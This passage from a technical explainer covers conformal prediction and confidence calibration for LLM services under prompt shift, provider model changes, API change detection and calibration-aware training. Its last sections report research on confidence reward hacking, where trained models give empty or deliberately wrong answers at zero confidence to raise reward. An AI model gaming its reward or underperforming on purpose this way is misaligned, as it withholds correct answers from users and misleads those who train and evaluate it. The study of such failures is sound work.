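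A service can allow for some shift by setting a higher coverage target. A 95% target guarantees 90% coverage for any distance up to 0.05. For a distance of 0.1, guaranteeing 90% coverage would require a 100% target, which means returning every option.

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how much coverage a small open model lost on harder questions. They set thresholds on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, aiming for 88% coverage. Coverage was 87.9% on new GSM8K problems, 83.6% on algebra problems from MATH, 76.8% on a broader selection from MATH, and 70.4% on graduate-level science questions.

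A deployer without labels for the new questions can't use the bound to estimate how much coverage has been lost, because measuring d requires knowing the right option's score. Prompts alone can be misleading. After the regulator revises its advice, coverage may collapse even though the prompts and the model's outputs look the same as before. The partner clinic's format may make every prompt look different without affecting the scores. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated distances of 0.06 to 0.29 for their three shifts, but calculating one of their features, the share of problems the model solved, also required the right answers.

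A service with labels for the new questions doesn't need the distance, since it can measure coverage directly.

### Reweighting the old questions

If only the mix of questions has changed, the old labels are still right, but some types of question are too common among them and others too rare. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with weights. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which says how many times more common question x is among new questions than among calibration questions. For a new question x, calibration question i gets the weight

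pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x))

The new question gets the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total, and counts as if its score were infinite. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration questions scoring at or below it have weights that add up to at least 1 − α. If the weights of all the calibration questions add up to less than that, the set has to include every option. When every w is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

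Covariate shift changes one step of the proof. Suppose we know all n + 1 questions but not which one is new. Exchangeability made each question equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift that probability is proportional to w. Weighting the scores by these probabilities restores coverage of at least 1 − α, as long as the ratios w are exact.

Suppose 270 of the service's 300 graded questions are about common medicines and 30 are about rare ones. When the share of rare medicines rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for common medicines and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for rare ones. The threshold now depends heavily on 30 questions, so it varies more between calibration sets. A common rule of thumb measures this loss as an effective sample size:

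effective size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here it is 300²/433, or 208 questions.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a shift they created. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage against a 90% target, and weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. As expected, coverage varied more between trials than without a shift.

Guarantees for a single calibration set are harder to obtain. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then only as tight as it would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller. For the medicines service, that would be equivalent to having 14 labels instead of 300.

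### Why the ratios are hard to estimate for prompts

The service could count common and rare medicines, but it can't count prompts, because almost every prompt is unique. The usual solution is to train a classifier to distinguish new prompts from old ones. If it gives a prompt a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is

w = p / (1 − p) × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

Text contains so much detail that a good classifier may separate the two groups almost perfectly. Suppose the groups are equally large and the classifier gives every old prompt a 1% probability of being new and every new prompt 99%. The 300 graded questions then have weights of 1/99 each, or about 3 in total, while the new question has a weight of 99. That is 97% of the total weight, so every set includes all four options. The classifier may have learned only the partner clinic's format, which doesn't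 affect whether the model answers correctly.

### Choosing weights in advance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, avoid estimating ratios. The deployer gives each calibration question a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with higher weights for questions it expects to resemble new ones. The new question gets a weight of 1. The threshold is again a weighted one, and for independent questions coverage falls short of the target by at most

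2 Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of calibration question i and the new question. The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which swaps the two questions and so changes the data in two places.

Suppose half of the service's 300 graded questions are a year old, with a distance of 0.2 from current ones, and the other half have a distance of zero. With equal weights, the shortfall could be as much as 2 × 150 × 0.2/301, or 20 percentage points. If the service gives the old questions a weight of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 6/166, or 3.6 points. If the prompts change gradually, the service can shrink the weights by a constant factor with each step into the past. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of the weighted version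 stayed close to it.

This method works for any kind of change, including a change in the right answers, and if nothing has changed, coverage is still at least 90%. Weighted conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that when its ratios are badly estimated. But the deployer has to guess which weights to use, and can't compute how far coverage falls below 90% after a change because the distances are unknown.

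### Weights from prompt embeddings

Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches in Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP), which needs graded old questions and an ungraded batch of new ones:

1. Convert all the questions into embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish old from new embeddings, and use it to estimate a ratio ŵᵢ for each graded question.
3. Replace the new question's ratio with a fixed number λ, by default the largest ŵᵢ.
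4. Compute one weighted threshold and use it for the whole new batch.

If πᵢ = ŵᵢ / (Σŵ + λ) is the final weight of graded question i, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[πᵢ · TVᵢ]

where TVᵢ measures how much the distribution of all the scores changes when question i and the new question swap scores. The loss is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. That is plausible for many topics but far from certain, since two questions about lithium can have almost the same embedding and differ greatly in difficulty. As with the earlier bounds, the deployer can't calculate the loss without labels.

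In the example of the clinic's format, replacing the new question's ratio with λ prevents the useless sets. All 300 graded questions have a ratio of 1/99, so λ is also 1/99 and the threshold is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. Lin and colleagues write that uniformly low ratios make DS-CP more cautious, but with the default λ, only the relative sizes of the ratios affect the threshold. DS-CP therefore makes no adjustment if the new questions are equally unlike all the old ones, even though the old labels may be worthless.

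Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. This gave 272 ordered pairs for each of 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The target coverage was 90%, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well below that on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. DS-CP had higher median coverage for every model and far fewer severe shortfalls, though its prediction sets were moderately larger. The results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier.

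DS-CP improved coverage most where the ordinary method had failed worst, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that it adapts to the shift. But a higher threshold for every pair could produce much the same pattern, because low coverage has more room to rise. Comparing DS-CP with the ordinary method at a 95% target would help to settle this. The experiments used the models' logits and questions with six listed options, so it is not yet known how well DS-CP would work for free-text replies.

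### When long answers contain new kinds of errors

For long answers, the calibration data consist of claims, and a guarantee can fail because the claims change. Yi Chen and colleagues tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* by applying conformal claim filtering to replies that models wrote when given a reference text. Their datasets covered biographies, mathematics and Google searches.

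In the first test, Chen and colleagues filtered replies from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They calibrated once on 50 of the model's own replies and once on the GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto labelled by hand. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of replies without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most of all in mathematics. Some scores based on entailment still met the target but kept few true claims, and their results changed with other small models. A deployer therefore can't safely calibrate on someone else's labelled claims, even for the same kind of question.

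The second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new replies with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the false claims and kept only those it rated as ones it might have produced itself. Correctness dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. This is unsurprising because a reply counts as correct only if the filter removes every false claim. If a filter catches 90% of false claims and its mistakes are independent, it fully corrects a reply with one false claim 90% of the time, but a reply with three only 73% of the time.

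Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration replies too, while keeping the proportion in the test replies at 25%. When the calibration proportion was 10%, correctness was still far below the target. At 25%, it met the target, but many more replies were left empty. Recalibration restores the guarantee by raising the threshold, which deletes more true claims as well as more false ones. A deployer also won't know the right proportion in advance.

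In the study's tests on biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference text did as well as or better than language models asked to rate the claim. Larger language models were not consistently better raters than smaller ones. The study estimates that the entailment model needs about 29 times less computation per call than gpt-oss-20b, and nearly 150 times less if the language model's score is averaged over five calls. These results support checking every reply from the medicines service against the official leaflet. However, the tests assumed that the reference text contained everything needed for the answer, and a real search won't always find such a text.

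### Adjusting the threshold as verdicts arrive

A service that keeps learning whether its sets were right can correct its threshold without modelling the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and update it after each question:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits.

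After T questions, the observed miss rate satisfies

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

for any sequence of questions and answers, even one that an adversary has chosen. The proof is short. When αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every option, so it can't miss and αₜ has to rise. When αₜ exceeds 1, it returns nothing, so it has to miss and αₜ falls. As a result, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives αₜ₊₁ after the last question as α₁ plus γT times the difference between α and the miss rate. Since that total can't leave the range, the difference has to shrink as T grows.

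The guarantee is weak until the service has collected many verdicts. With a step size of γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T. It allows a miss rate of 70% after 300 verdicts and takes about 18,000 to fall to one percentage point, though real performance may be much better than this worst case. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the bound to 19/T, or 6 points after 300 verdicts, but then three misses in a row push αₜ from 0.1 to −0.035, and the service has to return all four options for at least the next seven questions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the best step size depends on how fast the ideal αₜ is changing, which the deployer doesn't know. Later variants listed in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) are designed to reduce this dependence.

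The guarantee also covers only the average over time. A method that returned every option for nine out of ten questions and nothing for the tenth would satisfy a guarantee of 90% coverage. The method must be able to return a set that covers every possible answer, so a service that builds sets from free-text samples has to include a label such as "everything else" or count abstentions as hits.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, where the right answer becomes known without anyone having to label it. Fixed thresholds failed badly at times, for example on the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones kept coverage close to 90%. *Green SARC* (2026) has a similar advantage, because it predicts the cost of running AI agents, and the actual cost is soon known. When calibrated on short conversations and applied to long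 ones, a fixed threshold was needlessly strict, reaching 98.8% coverage against a 90% target. The adaptive method, with a step size of 0.02, brought coverage to 90.0%. Online methods aimed more directly at language models are starting to appear, such as *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), which adds weights for drift to online conformal risk control.

The medicines service rarely learns whether a reply was right, but it can ask the pharmacist to grade a random sample and update αₜ only on those questions. Because the sample is random, the long-run miss rate on graded questions is also the expected rate on the rest. Updating on complaints, or only on replies that went to the pharmacist anyway, would not work. If the pharmacist checks only sets with several options, the service never learns of its misses on sets with one option, and αₜ may rise while those misses become more common.

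### Do confidence maps transfer between domains?

Platt scaling and the other maps don't guarantee coverage, but they can also become inaccurate when the prompts change. A score of 0.85 may correspond to 80% accuracy on common medicines and 50% on rare ones.

*BaseCal* (2026) measured this for temperature scaling with Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions. ECE was on average 0.089 higher when the temperature had been fitted on a different set than when it had been fitted on the same one. But when Yeh and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets and applied it to the other two, both of their performance measures improved for every pair. The scores that transferred best were based on how much sampled replies varied in meaning.

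These results are compatible, because a borrowed map can be much better than none and still worse than one fitted to the kind of questions it will be used on. When Dey and colleagues changed the difficulty, task or subject of the questions, maps fitted to the old labels had a higher average squared risk than a map adapted with ungraded new questions. Yeh and colleagues also found cases where a borrowed map did better than a local one, when the new dataset had so little miscalibration that there was almost nothing to fit the local map to.

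Some evidence also suggests that the relation between confidence and correctness is fairly stable. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) used such a relation to guide a model's choice of tokens, and calibrating on general instructions worked nearly as well as calibrating on the task itself. That result concerns individual tokens, though, and whole answers may behave differently. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains one calibrator on many combinations of models and datasets for use on unseen ones. Its training data represented unseen tasks much better with three models and ten datasets than with two models and five datasets. Changes in task can remain a problem even with access to a model's internal activations. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence signals learned from activations transferred between datasets that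 needed similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

If a service can afford only a few new labels, it can keep the old map and correct it for the new level of accuracy. Suppose right answers still have the same distribution of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, but wrong answers have become more common. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (new accuracy odds / old accuracy odds)

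where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, its odds fall from 4 to 1.5. A reply with a calibrated confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 3.4, so its new confidence is 0.77. That is below the service's threshold of 5/6, and the reply now goes to the pharmacist.

The correction is only as good as the estimate of the new accuracy. If 30 of 50 new verdicts are right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 46% to 74%, and the corrected confidence could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.86. With 200 verdicts and the same accuracy, the range for the corrected confidence narrows to 0.72 to 0.82, which is entirely below the threshold.

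## What happens when the provider changes the model or its settings?

The medicines service's thresholds can stop working even if callers keep asking the same questions. The scores they apply to depend on the model version, its temperature and reasoning effort, the numerical precision of its weights, the system prompt, the documents that retrieval finds, and the program that splits replies into claims. If a new splitter cuts replies into smaller claims, a flawed reply may contain more false ones, and the highest score among them will tend to rise. The old threshold then lets more flawed replies through. The thresholds also depend on the grader, because a stricter grader changes which replies count as right.

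The conformal proof requires the calibration scores and the new score to come from the same pipeline. If a change shifts the distribution of scores, the proof no longer applies, although the total variation distance between the old and new distributions still limits how far coverage can fall.

### How much coverage can a change of settings cost?

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated prediction sets under one group of settings and used them under another. They tested eight open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers. The 12 settings combined four temperatures, from 0.5 to 2, with three levels of precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per weight). Lowering the precision, which is called quantization, saves memory.

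The table shows average coverage across the eight models when they ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% target. "Matched" means calibration used the same settings. The remaining columns give the average and worst results for the 11 other calibration settings.

| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
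| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The calibration sets had at least 2,500 questions, so the large drops are not sampling noise. The earlier question about ibuprofen and lithium shows how such drops can arise. At temperature 1, the model gave the four options probabilities of 0.48, 0.37, 0.10 and 0.05. These flatten to 0.38, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.12 at temperature 2, and sharpen to 0.61, 0.36, 0.03 and 0.01 at 0.5. If the third option is right and calibration at temperature 2 produced a threshold of 0.15, the set of options that meet the threshold includes the right one at temperature 2, where its probability is 0.17, but not at 0.5, where it is 0.03.

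A mismatch in the other direction can also be harmful. On DBpedia-14, with the worst calibration setting for each temperature, the coverage of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 22%. Its sets contained 0.22 options on average, so at least 78% of them were empty. This is probably because the model is usually right on this task and gives its answer a probability close to 1 at low temperatures. A threshold calibrated there keeps only options with probabilities that high, and at higher temperatures even the right option's probability is too low.

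Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature or precision alone can cause these failures. Their averages don't establish this for precision, because nine of the 11 mismatched settings also differ in temperature.

### Two conservative repairs

The simpler fix is to compute a threshold for each setting the model might run under and always use the highest. The prediction sets are then at least as large as they would be with the current setting's own threshold, so coverage is at least 90% under any of those settings.

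The second repair tries to work out the setting from the model's output:

1. Compute a threshold for each setting with a 5% miss rate instead of 10%.
2. For a new question, count how many options each threshold would keep.
3. Use a classifier on these counts to produce a conformal set of plausible settings, which leaves out the true setting at most 5% of the time.
4. Apply the highest threshold among the plausible settings.

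The two error rates add up to at most 10%, but splitting the allowance makes each threshold stricter, and in these tests the second repair produced larger sets than the first. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, matched sets at a temperature of 0.5 contained 7.1 options on average, compared with 7.5 for the first repair and 8.6 for the second. Averaged over all four temperatures, the sizes were 7.1, 8.9 and 9.2, so the repaired sets excluded very few options.

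Mixing calibration examples from all 12 settings was not an adequate substitute, because it guarantees coverage only on average over the same mix. At 4 bits and temperature 0.5, its coverage on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%.

If the medicines service itself switches between low and high reasoning effort, it knows which one it used and can keep a separate threshold for each. The repairs are for settings it cannot see. They protect only against settings it was able to calibrate on, so they do not cover the provider's future changes.

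### Do these results apply to hosted models?

The failure of the proof applies to any model, but the size of the drop may differ in other models. The audit used small models with visible logits and applied temperature to them before computing the scores. Most current flagship models don't let a deployer change the temperature, which removes the largest source of variation in the experiment. Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test changes in reasoning effort or model version, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

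A deployer can still end up running a model at a different temperature from the one used to calibrate it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated October 21, 2026 returns an error for any request that includes a temperature. Claude Opus 4.6 accepts one under earlier versions. If a service calibrated that model at a temperature of 0.5, switched to the new API version, and fixed the error by deleting the parameter, the model would run at its default temperature of 1 with a threshold meant for 0.5.

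### What do providers promise?

The first defence is to request a specific model version. Anthropic treats every model ID from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards as a fixed snapshot and doesn't update its weights or configuration. Shorter names for earlier models point to the most recent dated snapshot. Google recommends its stable models for production but says only that they "usually don't change". It moves names ending in "latest" to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model, according to Google's *model versions* page.

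Preview models are riskier. On March 9, 2026, Google redirected the name gemini-3-pro-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so unchanged requests went to a different model.

Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and it gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which retires on January 22, 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service set their own retirement dates. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, while previews may get only two weeks, with exceptions for safety or compliance. However, it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Deployers can automatically check the shutdown date that OpenAI's API lists for each model.

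Providers can also shut down other parts of the pipeline. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts and evaluation graders it hosted. A service that keeps its prompts, graded examples and grading instructions in its own files won't lose them in a shutdown.

### How can a deployer notice an unannounced change?

Server faults or unannounced changes by the provider can alter a model's behavior even when its name stays the same. Comparing the text of two replies is a poor way to detect such changes, because replies from an unchanged model also vary in wording. Log-probabilities also vary between identical requests, but much less, so they are useful for statistical tests.

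Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its most probable alternatives. They collect ten responses at one time and ten at another, then average each token's log-probability within each batch. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over the m tokens they observed:

S = (1/m) Σ |old averageᵢ − new averageᵢ|

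A permutation test checks whether S is unusually large by shuffling the 20 responses into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Log-probability tracking was compared with two other tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its AUROC, the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, was 0.915, and running it hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14. A test that compared accuracy on 100 algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332, and one that compared longer replies to 25 prompts had an AUROC of 0.670 and would cost $146. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it had more trouble with LoRA, a lighter form that changes the weights far less. A change that small may not affect coverage,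 so an alarm is a reason to check the thresholds but doesn't show that they have failed.

The test is limited mainly by access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned them. GPT-5.4, for example, returns them only with reasoning off, so the test could miss a change that affects only how the model reasons.

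In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the output text. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, small numerical fluctuations make the model switch between the two tokens. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then writes the same token every time. To find border inputs, they send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. With five border inputs and three samples of each per check, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. It needs a very low temperature and a visible first token, which rules out most current flagship models.

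For open-weight models, a deployer can compare the API's outputs with those of a genuine copy run locally. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that can detect quantization, harmful fine-tuning and substituted models. Nobody outside the provider can make this comparison for a closed model.

The medicines service can instead rerun 100 fixed questions every week and compare the confidence scores. Because the questions stay the same, a consistent shift must come from the pipeline. If the difference between two runs of the same question has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.01, so a shift of 0.03 would be noticeable. At the earlier price of 2.8 cents per reply, this costs about $12 a month.

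A service can also monitor the size of its prediction sets without labels. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, mismatched calibration reduced the average set from 7.1 options to 4.0 as coverage fell. Sets also shrink when a model improves or callers ask easier questions, so the service would still need graded answers to know whether coverage had dropped.

### How often do hosted models change?

Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which different companies can host in different ways. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. If changes at different endpoints are independent, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year. The criteria for a suspected change were strict,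 but no provider confirmed one. Two of those contacted, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it regularly makes changes.

The later study of border inputs found lasting changes at 8 of 53 inexpensive endpoints within 23 days. One of them changed because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion, according to the company's public changelog. Chauvin and colleagues also cite problems at a large developer, Anthropic, where infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

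The risk therefore seems greatest for open-weight models on third-party hosts. A deployer using a fixed version from a large developer has less reason to expect the weights to change without notice, but still needs to check for faults.

### How many labels does it take to detect a drop in coverage?

Suppose the pharmacist marks the right option for a random sample of recent questions, and the service counts how often its sets missed that option. The check should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if coverage is still 90%, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

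| Coverage after the change | Graded questions needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 270 |
| 80% | 78 |
| 70% | 25 |

To detect a fall to 80%, the service raises an alarm if 13 or more of the 78 sets miss the correct answer. Exact binomial calculations give a 4.5% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detection. These figures assume that coverage was 90% to begin with. With 99 calibration questions, it could easily have been 87%, and the chance of an alarm without any change would then be 21%.

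Repeating the test every month for a year would carry a 43% chance of at least one false alarm and use 936 labels, three times the service's budget. Grading only when a fixed-question test or an unusual set size suggests a problem uses fewer labels. The service can then use bets like those for adopting a repair. It starts with 1 unit of money, doubles it after each miss, multiplies it by 8/9 after each hit, and raises an alarm at 20 units. If coverage is still at least 90%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The alarm takes about 75 graded questions on average if coverage has fallen to 80%, and about 12 if it has fallen to 51%, as in the worst MMLU-Pro result.

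### What must the service refit when a model retires?

A new model needs new scores, but much of the pharmacist's earlier work is still useful.

| Part of the pipeline | What to do |
|---|---|
| Questions, reference answers and marked options | keep, if callers still ask similar questions |
| Verdicts on the old model's free-text replies | keep for testing graders |
| Confidence maps and all thresholds on scores | refit on the new model's output |
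| Classifiers and learned weights for claims | test on new replies and retrain if necessary |
| The 5/6 rule for showing a reply | keep, but apply it only to recalibrated confidence |

Recalibrating for multiple-choice questions is inexpensive because the correct answers don't depend on the model. Drawing ten samples for each of 300 questions would cost $84 at the earlier price and take none of the pharmacist's time. The pharmacist would have to grade the new model's free-text replies, but with 60 days' notice could grade 300 of them at five a day while the old model continues to serve callers. The service should settle the new model's prompt and reasoning effort before recalibrating, since changing either afterwards would make the new thresholds unreliable.

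If the provider is retiring the model used as the grader, the service can run the new grader on replies that the pharmacist has already marked and measure how often it disagrees with the pharmacist. The service then has to regrade the calibration replies with the new grader and refit the thresholds.

Sometimes the replacement model doesn't return the score that the deployer calibrated. A service that uses GPT-4.1's log-probabilities has to switch models before GPT-4.1 shuts down, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. If Luna doesn't return log-probabilities for the service's requests, the service will have to choose a new confidence score before it can fit a new calibration map.

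## What can training change that an outside layer cannot?

A service that switches to a new model inherits the effects of the provider's training on that model's confidence. If the model states 95% confidence in right and wrong answers alike, no recalibration map can separate them. But a provider can also train a model to state its confidence accurately, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the results of this training with those of outside classifiers and maps.

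### How training makes a model overconfident

Providers train a model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

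Pre-training and post-training affect a model's probabilities differently. Suppose that in cases like ibuprofen with lithium, "avoid" is the right option 70% of the time and "monitor" 30% of the time. Pre-training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and the average penalty is lowest when the model assigns 0.7 and 0.3. Now suppose that post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer. A model that picks the options in those proportions is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a model that always picks "avoid" is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "avoid" towards 1, although "avoid" is still wrong in 30% of cases. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states 99% confidence or 50%.

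When a program can't check an answer, providers often score replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct.

They also compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use raised ECE further, to 0.22. The final ECE varied widely between models and was 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. OpenAI reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4 in 2023.

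A deployer may be able to undo part of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models an answer, either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident they were in it. Their stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. A deployer can therefore copy a reply into a new request, as if the user had written it, and ask for a confidence score. But the test covered all four options for each question, three of which were always wrong, so any method that lowered confidence would have looked good. The medicines service should check that copying the reply raises AUROC before paying for the extra call.

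Losing the ranking is more serious than losing the scale. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematical problems, rewarding only correctness. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.64 to 0.50 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.53 for the larger one. The smaller model's ECE barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.211, so a deployer watching only ECE would have missed the damage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports no such loss for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 before correctness-only training and 0.73 after it.

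In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) investigate a related problem with token probabilities in reasoning models. They sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models, and in at least 94% of replies the chosen option had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. This supports the earlier point that the final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Training that rewards only correctness can't fix this, because the model produces almost no cautious replies to reinforce.

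### A reward that charges for overconfidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer.

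Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it gets 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an expected reward of 0.49. If it states 0.95, it gets 0.9975 or −0.9025, and the expected reward drops to 0.43. For any probability p of being right,

expected reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence for any answer is its true probability of being right. With that confidence the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, earns 0.04 on average.

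This depends on the balance between the two terms. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone across the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. If the confidence penalty is doubled instead, the highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so the model does better on hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

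In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards, including the doubled penalty. On a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, accuracy was lower than after correctness-only training at every level of difficulty:

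| Questions | Correctness only | Doubled confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |

The relative loss was largest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematical problems and hardly changed on another. Tan and colleagues also derive the general conditions that rule out hacking. For rewards of this form, the penalty's weight can be at most 1, so RLCR uses the largest safe penalty.

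One of their safe rewards is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is the Behavioral Alignment Score from the earlier comparison of recalibrated models, so a provider can train directly on the average benefit to users with different risk thresholds. But training may not reach the reward's optimum. With this reward, accuracy on the easy part of one mathematical dataset was 33%, compared with 53% after correctness-only training.

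### RLCR against an outside classifier

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Two paragraphs were needed to answer each question, and the researchers removed none, one or both of them, so the model had to learn when it lacked information. They trained a second copy for correctness only and tried several ways of adding confidence scores to it. The most direct alternative to RLCR was a classifier, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that read the question, reasoning and answer and predicted whether the answer was right. The last three columns show averages over six datasets that neither system was trained on.

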